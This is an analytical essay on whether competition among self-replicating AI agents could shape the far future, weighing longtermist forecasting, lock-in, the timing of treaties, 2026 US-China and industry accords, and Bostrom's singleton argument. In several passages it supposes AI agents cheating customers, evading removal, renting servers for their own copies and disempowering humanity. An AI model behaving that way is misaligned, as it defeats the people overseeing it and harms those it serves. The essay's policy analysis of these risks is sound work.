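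His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could draw the line between those who still do useful work and those who don't. Assadi replied that today's useful systems will expect better ones to replace them, after which they too will live off their savings. That reply is strongest while AI keeps improving, but competition has the most time to settle once progress slows. The protection might therefore weaken just when people most needed it, unless, as Assadi tentatively suggests, AI systems also wanted to retire. Secure property would prevent theft, but faster growers could still gain an ever larger share of the total.

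The estimate is harder still because each of the three conditions can be partly met. Suppose a treaty covers 99% of the world's resources, and the one holdout grows at 10% a year while everyone else grows at 9%. The holdout needs about 500 years to reach half of the total. An incomplete treaty could therefore leave centuries in which to contain the holdout or persuade it to join, though far less time if the same growth gap applied per week instead of per year. Moderate coordination and moderate defensive advantage might also succeed together where neither would alone, and a formula based only on whether each is "strong" misses that. Partial solutions can also decay, because somebody has to police those who enforce an agreement.

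### Whether an unchosen future would be bad

Assadi leaves this question open. He argues that fitness and goodness are different properties, so it would be strange if selection produced the best possible world. If the best futures are vastly better than merely good ones, even a pleasant future that nobody chose could count as value erosion. But that standard is so demanding that many deliberately chosen futures would fail it too.

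In Hear This Idea, he guesses that an evolutionary future would probably be better than nothing and that people should try to improve on it without taking extreme risks. He would be more optimistic if animals turned out to have experienced more happiness than suffering over the history of life. The prospect also looks better if wellbeing means getting what one wants, because evolved creatures tend to want at least some of what their surroundings provide.

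The AI researcher Beren (2026) is more hopeful in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*. He points out that human kindness and fairness came out of harsh competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Competition also doesn't have to make everything alike. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which helps explain why the ocean contains many kinds of plankton.

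Beren expects such values to evolve only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory of who cheated. They must also find it too hard to calculate in each case whether cheating would benefit them, since otherwise they would not need general rules such as a ban on stealing. AI systems might not meet these conditions. Humans who no longer did useful work would be far weaker than the AI systems around them, and Carlsmith doubts that cooperation among the strong extends to the weak.

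Carlsmith thinks consciousness might survive if any intelligence that can reflect on itself is conscious. He still finds it plausible that a world of unrestrained competition would be very bad, and plausible enough that people should not simply let it happen.

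## Judging whether distant forecasts are reliable enough to act on

A strategist can learn from an estimate like Assadi's how likely competition is to decide the future, but not whether any action now would improve the result. Sceptics give several reasons to doubt that anyone could know this. The effects of an action may fade, or they may last and do harm. People forecast badly even a few years ahead, and the case that selection favours selfish AI is mostly verbal argument. Answering one of these doubts may not resolve the others.

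### Whether effects fade

Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that the actual effects of an act do not die out over time. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had written in 1973 that remote consequences dwindle to nothing "like the furthermost ripples on a pond", which would mean a strategist could ignore them. In Greaves's example, someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child later that day. Even so short a delay almost certainly means a different sperm and a different child. Everything that child goes on to do is then among the effects of stopping to help, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

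These effects don't reliably cancel out either. If each one is independent and equally likely to add or subtract a unit of good, the total tends to get further from zero as the number of effects grows. After a million effects, it will be about 800 units from zero on average, in either direction.

However, a decision depends on what someone can expect beforehand. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and we have no reason to think one is more likely than the other. Greaves gives the two possibilities equal probability, so they cancel out. An action can therefore change history enormously and still wash out, because it leaves the expected value of the far future unchanged.

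### Whether anyone can tell help from harm

Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for a harder problem, in which there are real reasons on both sides. For example, handing out bednets saves children from malaria, but it also changes the size of later populations. Serious people disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad, and these later effects could outweigh the lives saved. Calling the arguments evenly balanced would be arbitrary, since they rest on quite different considerations.

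A limit on copying AI agents raises the same difficulty. It might keep people in control during a dangerous period, but it might also hold back careful developers while reckless ones ignore it and gain a larger share of the world's computing power.

Greaves considers describing such beliefs with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the limit would do either 100 units of long-term good or 100 units of harm, and the evidence narrows the chance of good only to between 30% and 70%. The expected long-term value then ranges from −40 to +40. Under the most permissive rule Greaves discusses, an option is acceptable unless another option does better on every probability in the range, so the strategist may either impose the limit or not. If the limit also prevented 50 units of harm in the next few years, its total would range from +10 to +90, and imposing it would be the only acceptable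 choice. Near-term benefits can determine the choice in this way when the long-term stakes are of similar size, but not when those stakes are astronomical.

Greaves allows that there may be no special problem here, and that people may simply have to settle on a probability and act. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues instead that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

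### What the forecasting record shows

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney reports that experts on politics and economics often forecast little better than chance, and that their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, though Tarsney notes that it stayed above chance. Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses. "Long-term" in this research usually means ten years or more. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts for more than a century ahead that could be scored for accuracy.

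A good theory can sometimes support a forecast that has no track record, but it must be precise enough to check. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. Cowen wanted any model to reflect that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and he doubted that most people want ruthless assistants.

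Cowen also wanted the analysis to include contracts between a principal, who pays for work, and an agent, whose effort the principal can't fully observe. If an AI agent doesn't mind risk, a contract can leave it with all the gains and losses from its work, so it has every reason to work as well as the principal would like. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat. If it shirks altogether, people will stop investing in it, which is again selection by humans. The argument assumes that the agent values the payment and can't simply take it, so Cowen applies the argument only to the earlier stages.

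His demand is reasonable, because the outcome can depend on a number that a verbal argument leaves out. In the earlier example of agents that cheat customers, the outcome depended on whether developers caught more than about 9% of the cheats. Lo and Zhao's theorems address part of his complaint by showing how fast a population can adapt. But their model assumes how often each action succeeds, so it can't be used to predict whether buyers would reward ruthlessness. Other formal models from 2026 deal more directly with incentives, but someone would still have to measure what share of cheats developers catch.

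### How long an effect would have to last

Tarsney's own contribution is a way to calculate how durable an effect must be before the far future should drive a decision. He compares two uses of $1 million. Spent on public health in poor countries, it would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit of value. Alternatively, it could pay for research that slightly lowers the risk of human extinction. Tarsney counts only the benefits of this research that arrive more than 1,000 years from now. If humanity never leaves the solar system, their expected value is

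*p* × *v* × ∫₀^*T* e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *t* is the number of years after that first millennium and

- *p* is the amount by which the research raises the chance that civilisation survives the millennium;
- *v* is the value of civilisation per year, which he sets at 600,000 units, or 6 billion years of healthy life;
- *T* is the time at which the Earth may become uninhabitable, 500 million years from now;
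- *r* is the yearly rate of events that cancel the effect.

Tarsney estimates *p* by assuming that if everyone worked only on humanity's survival for 1,000 years, its chance of surviving would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks the true figure is probably much higher but deliberately uses an estimate unfavourable to the long-term case.

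Two kinds of event can cancel the effect. The civilisation that the research saved may later destroy itself anyway, or another intelligent species might have replaced humans if they had died out. After either event, it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. The chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−*rt*). If *r* is one in a thousand per year, this chance is 37% after 1,000 years and about one in 22,000 after 10,000 years.

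When many cancelling events are expected within the Earth's remaining lifetime, the expression is roughly *pv*/*r*. With Tarsney's numbers, the research beats public health only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or one cancelling event every 83 million years. He considers this requirement extremely demanding.

The result changes if people settle other stars. Tarsney assumes that they spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star supports 300 million people. The number of settled stars then grows with the cube of time, at different rates inside and outside the Milky Way. Under these assumptions, the research has the higher expected value if *r* is below about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years.

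| Average time between cancelling events | Value of the research if humanity stays near the Sun | Value if humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

(Public health has a value of 1.)

Nobody knows the true rate, and that uncertainty helps the long-term case. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to assign less than a one-in-a-thousand chance either to space settlement or to a settled civilisation being so stable that *r* is one in a million or lower. The chance that both hold is then at least one in a million. If both do hold, the research is worth 47 million units, so its expected value is at least 47 times that of public health. Tarsney is uneasy about letting tiny chances of enormous value decide the matter, which philosophers call "Pascalian"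 after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. On pessimistic assumptions, he says, nearly all of the advantage could depend on a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less.

The responses to selection mostly aim to change institutions or values, and Tarsney expects the effects of such changes to fade sooner than those of preventing extinction. People can repeal a rule, or they might have adopted it later anyway. Suppose a treaty on copying AI agents would last 200 years on average, and without it states would have agreed on the same rule after 300 years on average. Then *r* is 1/200 + 1/300, or about 0.0083. The treaty makes a difference for 120 years on average, and the chance that it still does after 1,000 years is about one in 4,000. It could easily be worth having for those 120 years, but its effects would last much longer only if a lock-in event happened while it was still making a difference.

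David Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, accepts that the far future may dominate some decisions but thinks such decisions are rare. For any option, larger long-term effects are usually less likely than smaller ones, and he asks whether their probability falls faster than their size grows. If the possible effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty is below one in a million, and astronomical effects add almost nothing to the expected value. Thorstad calls this rapid fall in probability "rapid diminution" and argues that it is common, because most of what people do has no large, lasting effect.

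Thorstad uses "washing out" for a separate problem, which Harris describes in *Summary* as an inability to predict the effects that do persist. Thorstad's other limiting factor is "option unawareness", which arises when people haven't thought of the options that would help the future most.

His main exception is the Space Guard Survey, in which the United States spent about $70 million to find 95% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Such an asteroid hits the Earth about once in 600,000 years, and Thorstad supposes a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would end humanity. He puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life, but the inputs he lists give about $42,000 at his lowest estimate of the future population, 10 trillion people. With a hundred times as many people, the cost falls to about $420, well below the several thousand dollars that the best short-term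 charities need to save a life. His example therefore depends more on the size of the future population than he suggests. But scientists can at least estimate the frequency of impacts from evidence, and no one can yet do that for the spread of selfish AI.

Tarsney and Thorstad differ mainly over how much probability to give to extremely lasting effects. Tarsney gives a very stable civilisation a one-in-a-thousand chance, which is enough for those effects to matter, while under Thorstad's bell curve they hardly count. Lock-in is the most plausible source of lasting effects from AI policy. Thorstad would put the burden of proof on anyone who relies on it, which seems right for expensive measures.

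### Predicting a direction without the details

Some of this scepticism may not apply to arguments from selection, because they can predict a direction without predicting details. Doctors know that heavy use of an antibiotic favours resistant bacteria, even though they can't say which mutation will appear or where. Müller and colleagues claim that before COVID-19 scientists already knew every conceivable route by which a new animal disease could reach people, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts this, and notes that many epidemiologists thought influenza was the most likely cause of the next pandemic. Experts had foreseen the kind of event, which was enough to justify watching for outbreaks, but they couldn't prepare the right vaccine without knowing the particular virus.

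A prediction about which traits will spread holds only while conditions stay the same. If doctors stop using an antibiotic, bacteria resistant to it may lose their advantage. Similarly, skill at evading removal helps an AI agent only where people try to remove it. Laws, technology and the agents' competitors will change over the centuries, so what spreads this decade is weak evidence of what will spread in the year 3000.

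Some sceptics point out that constant upheaval has undone most past attempts to settle the future. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. He thinks that new technology, such as AI systems that enforce a constitution, could end the upheaval. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who infers endless change from past change, but it doesn't help a strategist who can't influence the final outcome.

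MacAskill also argues that, to be consistent, sceptics should doubt that AI takeover would be bad in the long run, a conclusion many of them would dislike. People who think that most effects wash out often make an exception for extinction, because an empty universe stays empty. AI takeover doesn't fit this exception, since AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. Calling that outcome bad in the long run means judging that their civilisation would be worse than one that humans control. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow this judgement while refusing to judge, for example, whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

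If humans went extinct, another civilisation might eventually take their place. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would probably build one. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Together these guesses imply a roughly 75% chance that another civilisation would replace humanity. If the replacements would do as well as humans, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

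The argument about takeover shows that the sceptics are inconsistent, but not that anyone can predict the far future. A sceptic could consistently stop worrying about the long-run effects of both takeover and selection. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who opposes takeover because it would harm people alive today. And some comparisons may be easier than others. A person could have good reason to expect little of value from AI systems indifferent to suffering, yet have no idea which country would shape the future better. MacAskill replies that futures under human direction probably differ dramatically in value too, but this doesn't show that anyone can tell in advance which would be better.

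### Acting before the evidence is in

Müller and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait for reliable forecasts. They cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" where damage may be serious or irreversible. They go further than the declaration by arguing that, since some experts believe AI could cause human society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

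Boudry answers that the precautionary principle is biased against new technology and may be incoherent, because rejecting a technology can also do serious harm. He blames the principle for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution in places that kept burning fossil fuels because people opposed nuclear power. During the pandemic, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots.

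Boudry is more sympathetic to a narrower rule, which he describes as an "anti-catastrophe principle", for technologies whose risks are truly bad and irreversible. Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a long-standing critic of the precautionary principle, accepts this rule. If the experts who fear the collapse of civilisation are right, Boudry writes, not even the prospect of immortality would justify the gamble. But he doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies anyone to say whether a system would have goals of its own, and he would rather hear from psychologists and biologists on that question. That objection is weaker against Müller and Szathmáry, who are biologists.

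The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The declaration calls for cost-effective measures, and Boudry's examples are measures that he says did more harm than good. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would probably cost little because few useful products need to copy themselves without permission. Planning for the worst is much less helpful when both courses could end in catastrophe. For example, a world authority might prevent ruinous competition, but it might also become a tyranny that nobody could remove.

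### Which claims each strategy needs

A strategist can avoid much of this difficulty by splitting a forecast about selection into four claims, because few responses depend on all of them. The mechanism claim is that AI agents will reproduce, vary and compete without effective human control. The direction claim is that certain traits will then spread. The timing claim is about when competition will begin and when its results will become hard to reverse. The influence claim is that acting now would change the outcome for the better, for long enough to matter.

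| Response | What it most needs to be true | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Early coordination | Waiting would make agreement harder, and the rules would hold | Which traits would spread |
| A single world authority | All four claims, with high confidence, because a mistake might be permanent | Very little |
| Limits on copying | Agents could soon reproduce without human approval | What happens after several centuries |
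| Making good values competitive | People can tell which behaviour current rules reward | The date of any lock-in, if people can keep adjusting the rules |
| Fixing values in advance | The chosen values would last and would still deserve to | How competition would otherwise unfold |
| Keeping many values in play | One set of values might otherwise win for good | Which values are best |

Each claim needs different evidence. For the claim about mechanism, Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. This system shows lasting change within a run but not reproduction. A line of agents that rented its own servers and survived attempts to remove it would be strong evidence for the mechanism. If escaped copies kept dying out within days, even as the agents became more capable, the claim would look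 much weaker.

Companies could test forecasts about the direction of selection by tracking honest and dishonest variants of the same agent through thousands of deployments and counting how many copies of each their customers kept. If the dishonest variants gained nothing even where nobody was checking, Hendrycks's argument would be much weaker. Forecasts about timing are harder to test, but forecasters can estimate the probability that early milestones will occur by specific dates, such as the first population of agents to sustain itself for a month, and others can score those estimates. Accurate five-year forecasts wouldn't validate a 500-year forecast, but repeated failures would be a good reason to distrust one.

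The claim that influence will last is the hardest to support with data. Suppose fifty comparable treaties had each run for 20 years without failing. If treaties fail independently and at a constant rate, those 1,000 treaty-years would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.3% a year. That limit is more than twenty times the rate at which Tarsney's research stops being worthwhile in the space case, so even this perfect record couldn't show that a rule would last for tens of thousands of years. Anyone who expects it to last that long needs evidence that something new, such as enforcement by AI systems, would make it far more durable than past treaties.

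## Deciding what must be agreed before AI populations compete

An agreement about AI agents probably needs a lock-in event to affect the far future, so its timing matters as much as its content. States may lose the means to get the rule they want if they wait too long, or make a mistake permanent if they act too early.

### How the chance to agree could close

The number of parties that must agree will probably grow, which would make agreement harder. Suppose a rule on AI agents needs the consent of every developer, and each has a 95% chance of consenting. The chance that all of them consent is about 74% with six developers and about 5% with sixty. This assumes their decisions are independent, but a few powerful governments could probably get many developers to consent. Even so, each newcomer is another party to persuade and monitor.

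A rule also becomes harder to pass once people have built businesses that it would harm. A limit on agents that start their own copies would cost most companies little today. If such agents later earned much of a company's income, its owners and staff would have good reason to fight the limit, and the government that taxed the company might too. Governments sometimes overcome such resistance, as they did when they restricted ozone-damaging chemicals.

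Humans could also lose their bargaining power. Rulers today need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, an institution could automate all the work it needed to survive (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023, *AGI and Lock-in*). A strike or a mutiny would then no longer threaten it. Agents that paid for their own computing power would be in a similar position, and humans would have little to offer them in return for accepting a limit.

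### How an arrangement could become permanent

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any goal for millions of years. The institution would first have to preserve its goal. Its founders could leave behind a mind that understood their intentions and could judge cases they had never imagined, whereas the founders of a state leave a text whose meaning later generations dispute. If error-corrected copies of that mind were stored in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy it.

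The institution would then have to keep acting on the goal, which is harder because AGI systems must go on learning and their values might shift as they do. For a difficult decision, the institution could start up an unused copy of the original system, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for a ruling. It could also brief several copies in different ways and take a majority vote. Voting removes random errors, but it doesn't help if the same facts sway every copy in the same direction. A very cautious institution might therefore ban some kinds of philosophy, or even halt technological progress, but it might then never leave the Earth, in which case it would be destroyed when the Earth is.

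Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with unchallenged military and economic power, which would let it watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival or settling space on their own. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its designers intend.

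MacAskill's essay for Forethought applies the argument to politics. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and occasionally reload the original version to check that later ones had stayed faithful. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, but they would need much better methods for working out a model's goals from its weights to trust each other's systems.

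MacAskill also describes ways individuals could make their values last. A ruler who never died, or who copied himself into every official post, would not need to worry about his successors. Other rulers could design citizens who sincerely supported the regime, which would make surveillance unnecessary. People might even alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics. Upheaval could also end once little was left to invent and either a single ruler or strong defences had stopped conquest.

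A government would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Whether this works depends on how quickly their risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first period. If the leaders halve it each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10%, they will eventually lose power, although they have a 35% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years.

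None of this necessarily stops selection. A reader's comment on MacAskill's own summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, suggests that if there were several immortal institutions with conflicting values, natural selection would operate among them. This is a good objection, because faithful copying preserves an institution's values but not its share of the world's resources. An institution whose values put it at a competitive disadvantage could shrink for the same reason as the spenders in the earlier example. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might stabilise without much effort if, among other things, AI systems were equally good at gaining power whatever their final goals. If some goals make it harder to gain power, stability would require a dominant power, an enforceable treaty or strong defences.

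Space could provide such defences, and MacAskill thinks it could also make the first division of property permanent. If star systems are easy to hold, a rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. He estimates that launching small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to galaxies beyond, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. The race could therefore start soon after AI made very rapid industrial growth possible. An earlier lead in launch capacity may matter too. In an interview with Forethought, its former researcher Avi Parrack discusses why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that lead to shut rivals out of space.

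MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future had an even chance of being worth 0 or 100, a fall of a third would be like learning that one outcome had about a 79% chance. So even on his estimate, a great deal would remain open in 2100. The figure is his personal judgement, and a strategist can't infer from it how much of the change anyone could steer.

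### The case for waiting

People will know more later. Nobody has yet seen a population of AI agents that sustains itself, so a rule written now might target the wrong thing. For instance, a ban on agents copying their own weights would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, where the agents seem to have spread ideas rather than copies of themselves.

Better AI could also make agreement easier by helping negotiators find acceptable terms and helping inspectors check compliance. MacAskill expects advanced systems to make far better forecasts than people can. He also worries about locking in today's moral views too soon. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances when older scientists die and a new generation replaces them, and moral progress may depend on something similar. Even an agreement on a few minimal norms could grow much more restrictive.

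The tools for a good agreement may arrive just as a leading country becomes able to do without one. MacAskill thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will begin in the next ten years. Many of the mechanisms for lock-in could then follow in quick succession. A country that gained a large lead in AI would have much less reason to sign a treaty, even though it would have excellent tools for verifying one.

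### Calculating whether to act now or wait

Suppose that a choice made now has a 50% chance of being right, and that ten more years of research would raise this to 70%. Let *h* be the chance in any year that the opportunity to choose disappears. The chance of eventually making the right choice by waiting is

0.7 × (1 − *h*)¹⁰

If *h* is 5%, this comes to 0.42, so acting now is better. If *h* is 2%, it comes to 0.57, and waiting is better. The two options are equally good when *h* is about 3.3%.

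The parties could also adopt a provisional rule now and review it in ten years. If they could still change it then, they would make a better-informed choice. Otherwise, the provisional rule would remain.

| Yearly chance that the opportunity disappears | Permanent choice now | Wait ten years | Provisional rule now, reviewed in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
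| 3.3% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

(The entries are the chances of ending up with the right rule.)

A provisional rule does best in every row, but only because the table assumes that people would be as free to change it as to adopt a first rule. In practice, some people would come to depend on it. If this halved the chance of revising the rule, the provisional option would still be best at 5%, but only barely better than waiting at 2%.

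The calculation also assumes that acting now is certain to produce an agreement, that the yearly risk is constant, and that a right rule is worth the same whenever it arrives. Its probabilities are all invented. MacAskill guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of an intelligence explosion over ten years. If an intelligence explosion always ended the opportunity and nothing else did, that would mean a yearly risk of about 4%, which is close enough to the break-even rate that a modest change in his guess would reverse the answer.

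The most important assumption is that a wrong rule is no worse than having no rule. If a wrong rule does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good, waiting is better than making a permanent choice now, even with a 5% yearly risk. A permanent world constitution could easily do that much harm if it were wrong, but a system of inspections is much less likely to, because the parties could abandon it if it turned out to be useless.

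### Which decisions need early agreement

The case for starting early is strongest for verification, because almost any later rule would need it. A country that wanted to limit the number of agents, tax them or ban certain designs would first have to know what was running and where. Keeping records of this from the beginning is fairly easy, but nobody could reconstruct them after millions of undocumented copies had spread across private machines. Inspectors also need time to test their methods against cheating. The main danger is that a government could use the same records to watch its citizens, so the agreement should settle who may see them.

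Rules for autonomous reproduction also need to come early, whatever their content. A few developers can prevent the first self-sustaining population, but once it exists, even a unanimous agreement among humans would not bind the agents. The rules can start with only a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both sides in the PNAS exchange support, and the parties can revise them as they learn which kinds of copying are dangerous.

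Claims in space are less urgent but could be harder to reverse. States will find it easier to agree on a fair division while none of them knows who would win a race. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate celestial bodies, but it created no agency to enforce the ban. Governments could agree now that no claim becomes final until a later conference decides who should own distant stars, and that no country may block another's access in the meantime.

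Other decisions, such as how heavily to tax agents that reinvest everything and whether AI systems should own property or vote, can wait because people can still change course and have a lot to learn. The choice of values for AI systems to hold forever can wait longest, if anyone should make it at all. Developers can't avoid giving today's systems some values, but they can replace those systems. But waiting is safe only while nobody else can settle these questions alone.

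### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. They wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time", and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company has reason to keep going whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown. The signatories wanted to make a pause possible but did not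 ask for one, which fits the case for building verification early.

In September, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026), each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and they committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls could help catch an agent that rented servers for its own copies, but only at companies that signed.

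The United States and China also made some progress. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times reported that they had also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

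Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. No separate session of the dialogue appears to have been publicly reported by early December. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

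All these efforts concern near-term risks, such as loss of control over AI research, cyber incidents and accidental war, rather than long-run selection among AI agents. They could still provide some of the verification that a later agreement on selection would need, but neither country has yet given the other a way to inspect its AI systems. The published terms also include no joint rule on autonomous reproduction or claims in space.

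Bringing in more countries will also be difficult. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

The warning channel offers an easier first step. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not reveal who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The two governments could decide that any group of AI agents found copying itself outside its developer's control counts as a serious incident. This would not require them to agree about the far future, and each would have an immediate interest in hearing about such a group before it spread.

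## Weighing a single world authority against the danger of concentrated power

Governments can abandon a warning channel or a voluntary accord whenever it suits them. Bostrom argued in 2004 that if competition is leading to a terrible outcome, only a singleton, meaning a single world authority, could reliably change its course. He also warned that a singleton might become a permanent global regime of oppression. A strategist has to weigh these two dangers with very little evidence about either.

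### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control selection

Bostrom begins by questioning the comforting idea that evolution, having produced minds and civilisation, will go on producing better things. The past record is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. Observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long history of progress, as humans do. And even if progress was bound to happen until now, it might not continue.

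Bostrom describes two ways things could go wrong even as technology advances. In one, people learn to scan brains and run the minds on computers. These "uploads" pay specialist programs to do parts of their thinking, starting with arithmetic and perhaps ending with decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals outcompete any upload that insists on doing everything itself. Eventually the world may contain only efficient modules, with nobody conscious to enjoy the wealth they produce. Bostrom fears this outcome because it would leave no one whose welfare matters, and he doesn't mind whether minds run on neurons or silicon.

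In the other scenario, the workers are still conscious, but the fittest of them do only dull, repetitive work. Love, jokes, music and games helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but may not help our successors.

Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail did. Agents that reproduce by copying don't have to attract mates, and if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, that would be a more efficient way to show its quality than writing a poem. Some displays also have no value in themselves, as when chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

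Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and these interests "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. They correspond to the spenders in the earlier example, and their rivals, which only maximise their fitness, correspond to the reinvestors. He sees two ways to protect the eudaemonic agents. One is to stop the rivals from arising. Error checks could prevent accidental changes when a mind is copied, but minds also change by learning and by combining with others. Some people alive today would also make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure if they could. Preventing all this might require a society that banned experiments and never changed, which Bostrom finds undesirable in itself.

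The other way is to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. A free market probably wouldn't do this by itself. A million people may all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but nobody pays because each knows that one contribution makes no noticeable difference.

A single country could impose the tax, but it would then face the same competition from other countries. Suppose it takes a tenth of each year's gain from its reinvestors and spends the money on art. Everyone's wealth there then grows at 9% a year, so the reinvestors stop gaining on the spenders. Wealth in a neighbouring country without the tax grows at 10%. If the two countries began with equal wealth, the one with the tax would own about 29% of their combined wealth after a century. Its government might foresee this and drop the tax long before then.

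This is a good argument against relying on one country, unless the country could defend itself however small its share became. It's a weaker argument for a world government, because Bostrom also counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. Almost any arrangement that coordinated the world well enough to control selection would meet his definition, so the claim that only a singleton could control selection is close to true by definition, and it leaves open how much power the arrangement needs.

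Bostrom's conclusion is also conditional. If competition by default destroys what people value, then avoiding this requires control over evolution, which requires a singleton. He says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition has this effect. Even if it does, he adds, people would still have to work out which policies make sense now.

### How varied singletons can be

In his 2006 essay on singletons, Bostrom describes some that nobody would recognise as a government. All advanced cultures might come to share basic values and act on them together. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it in daily life. A singleton could also deliberately keep many different societies within its borders, so that some could flourish if others failed.

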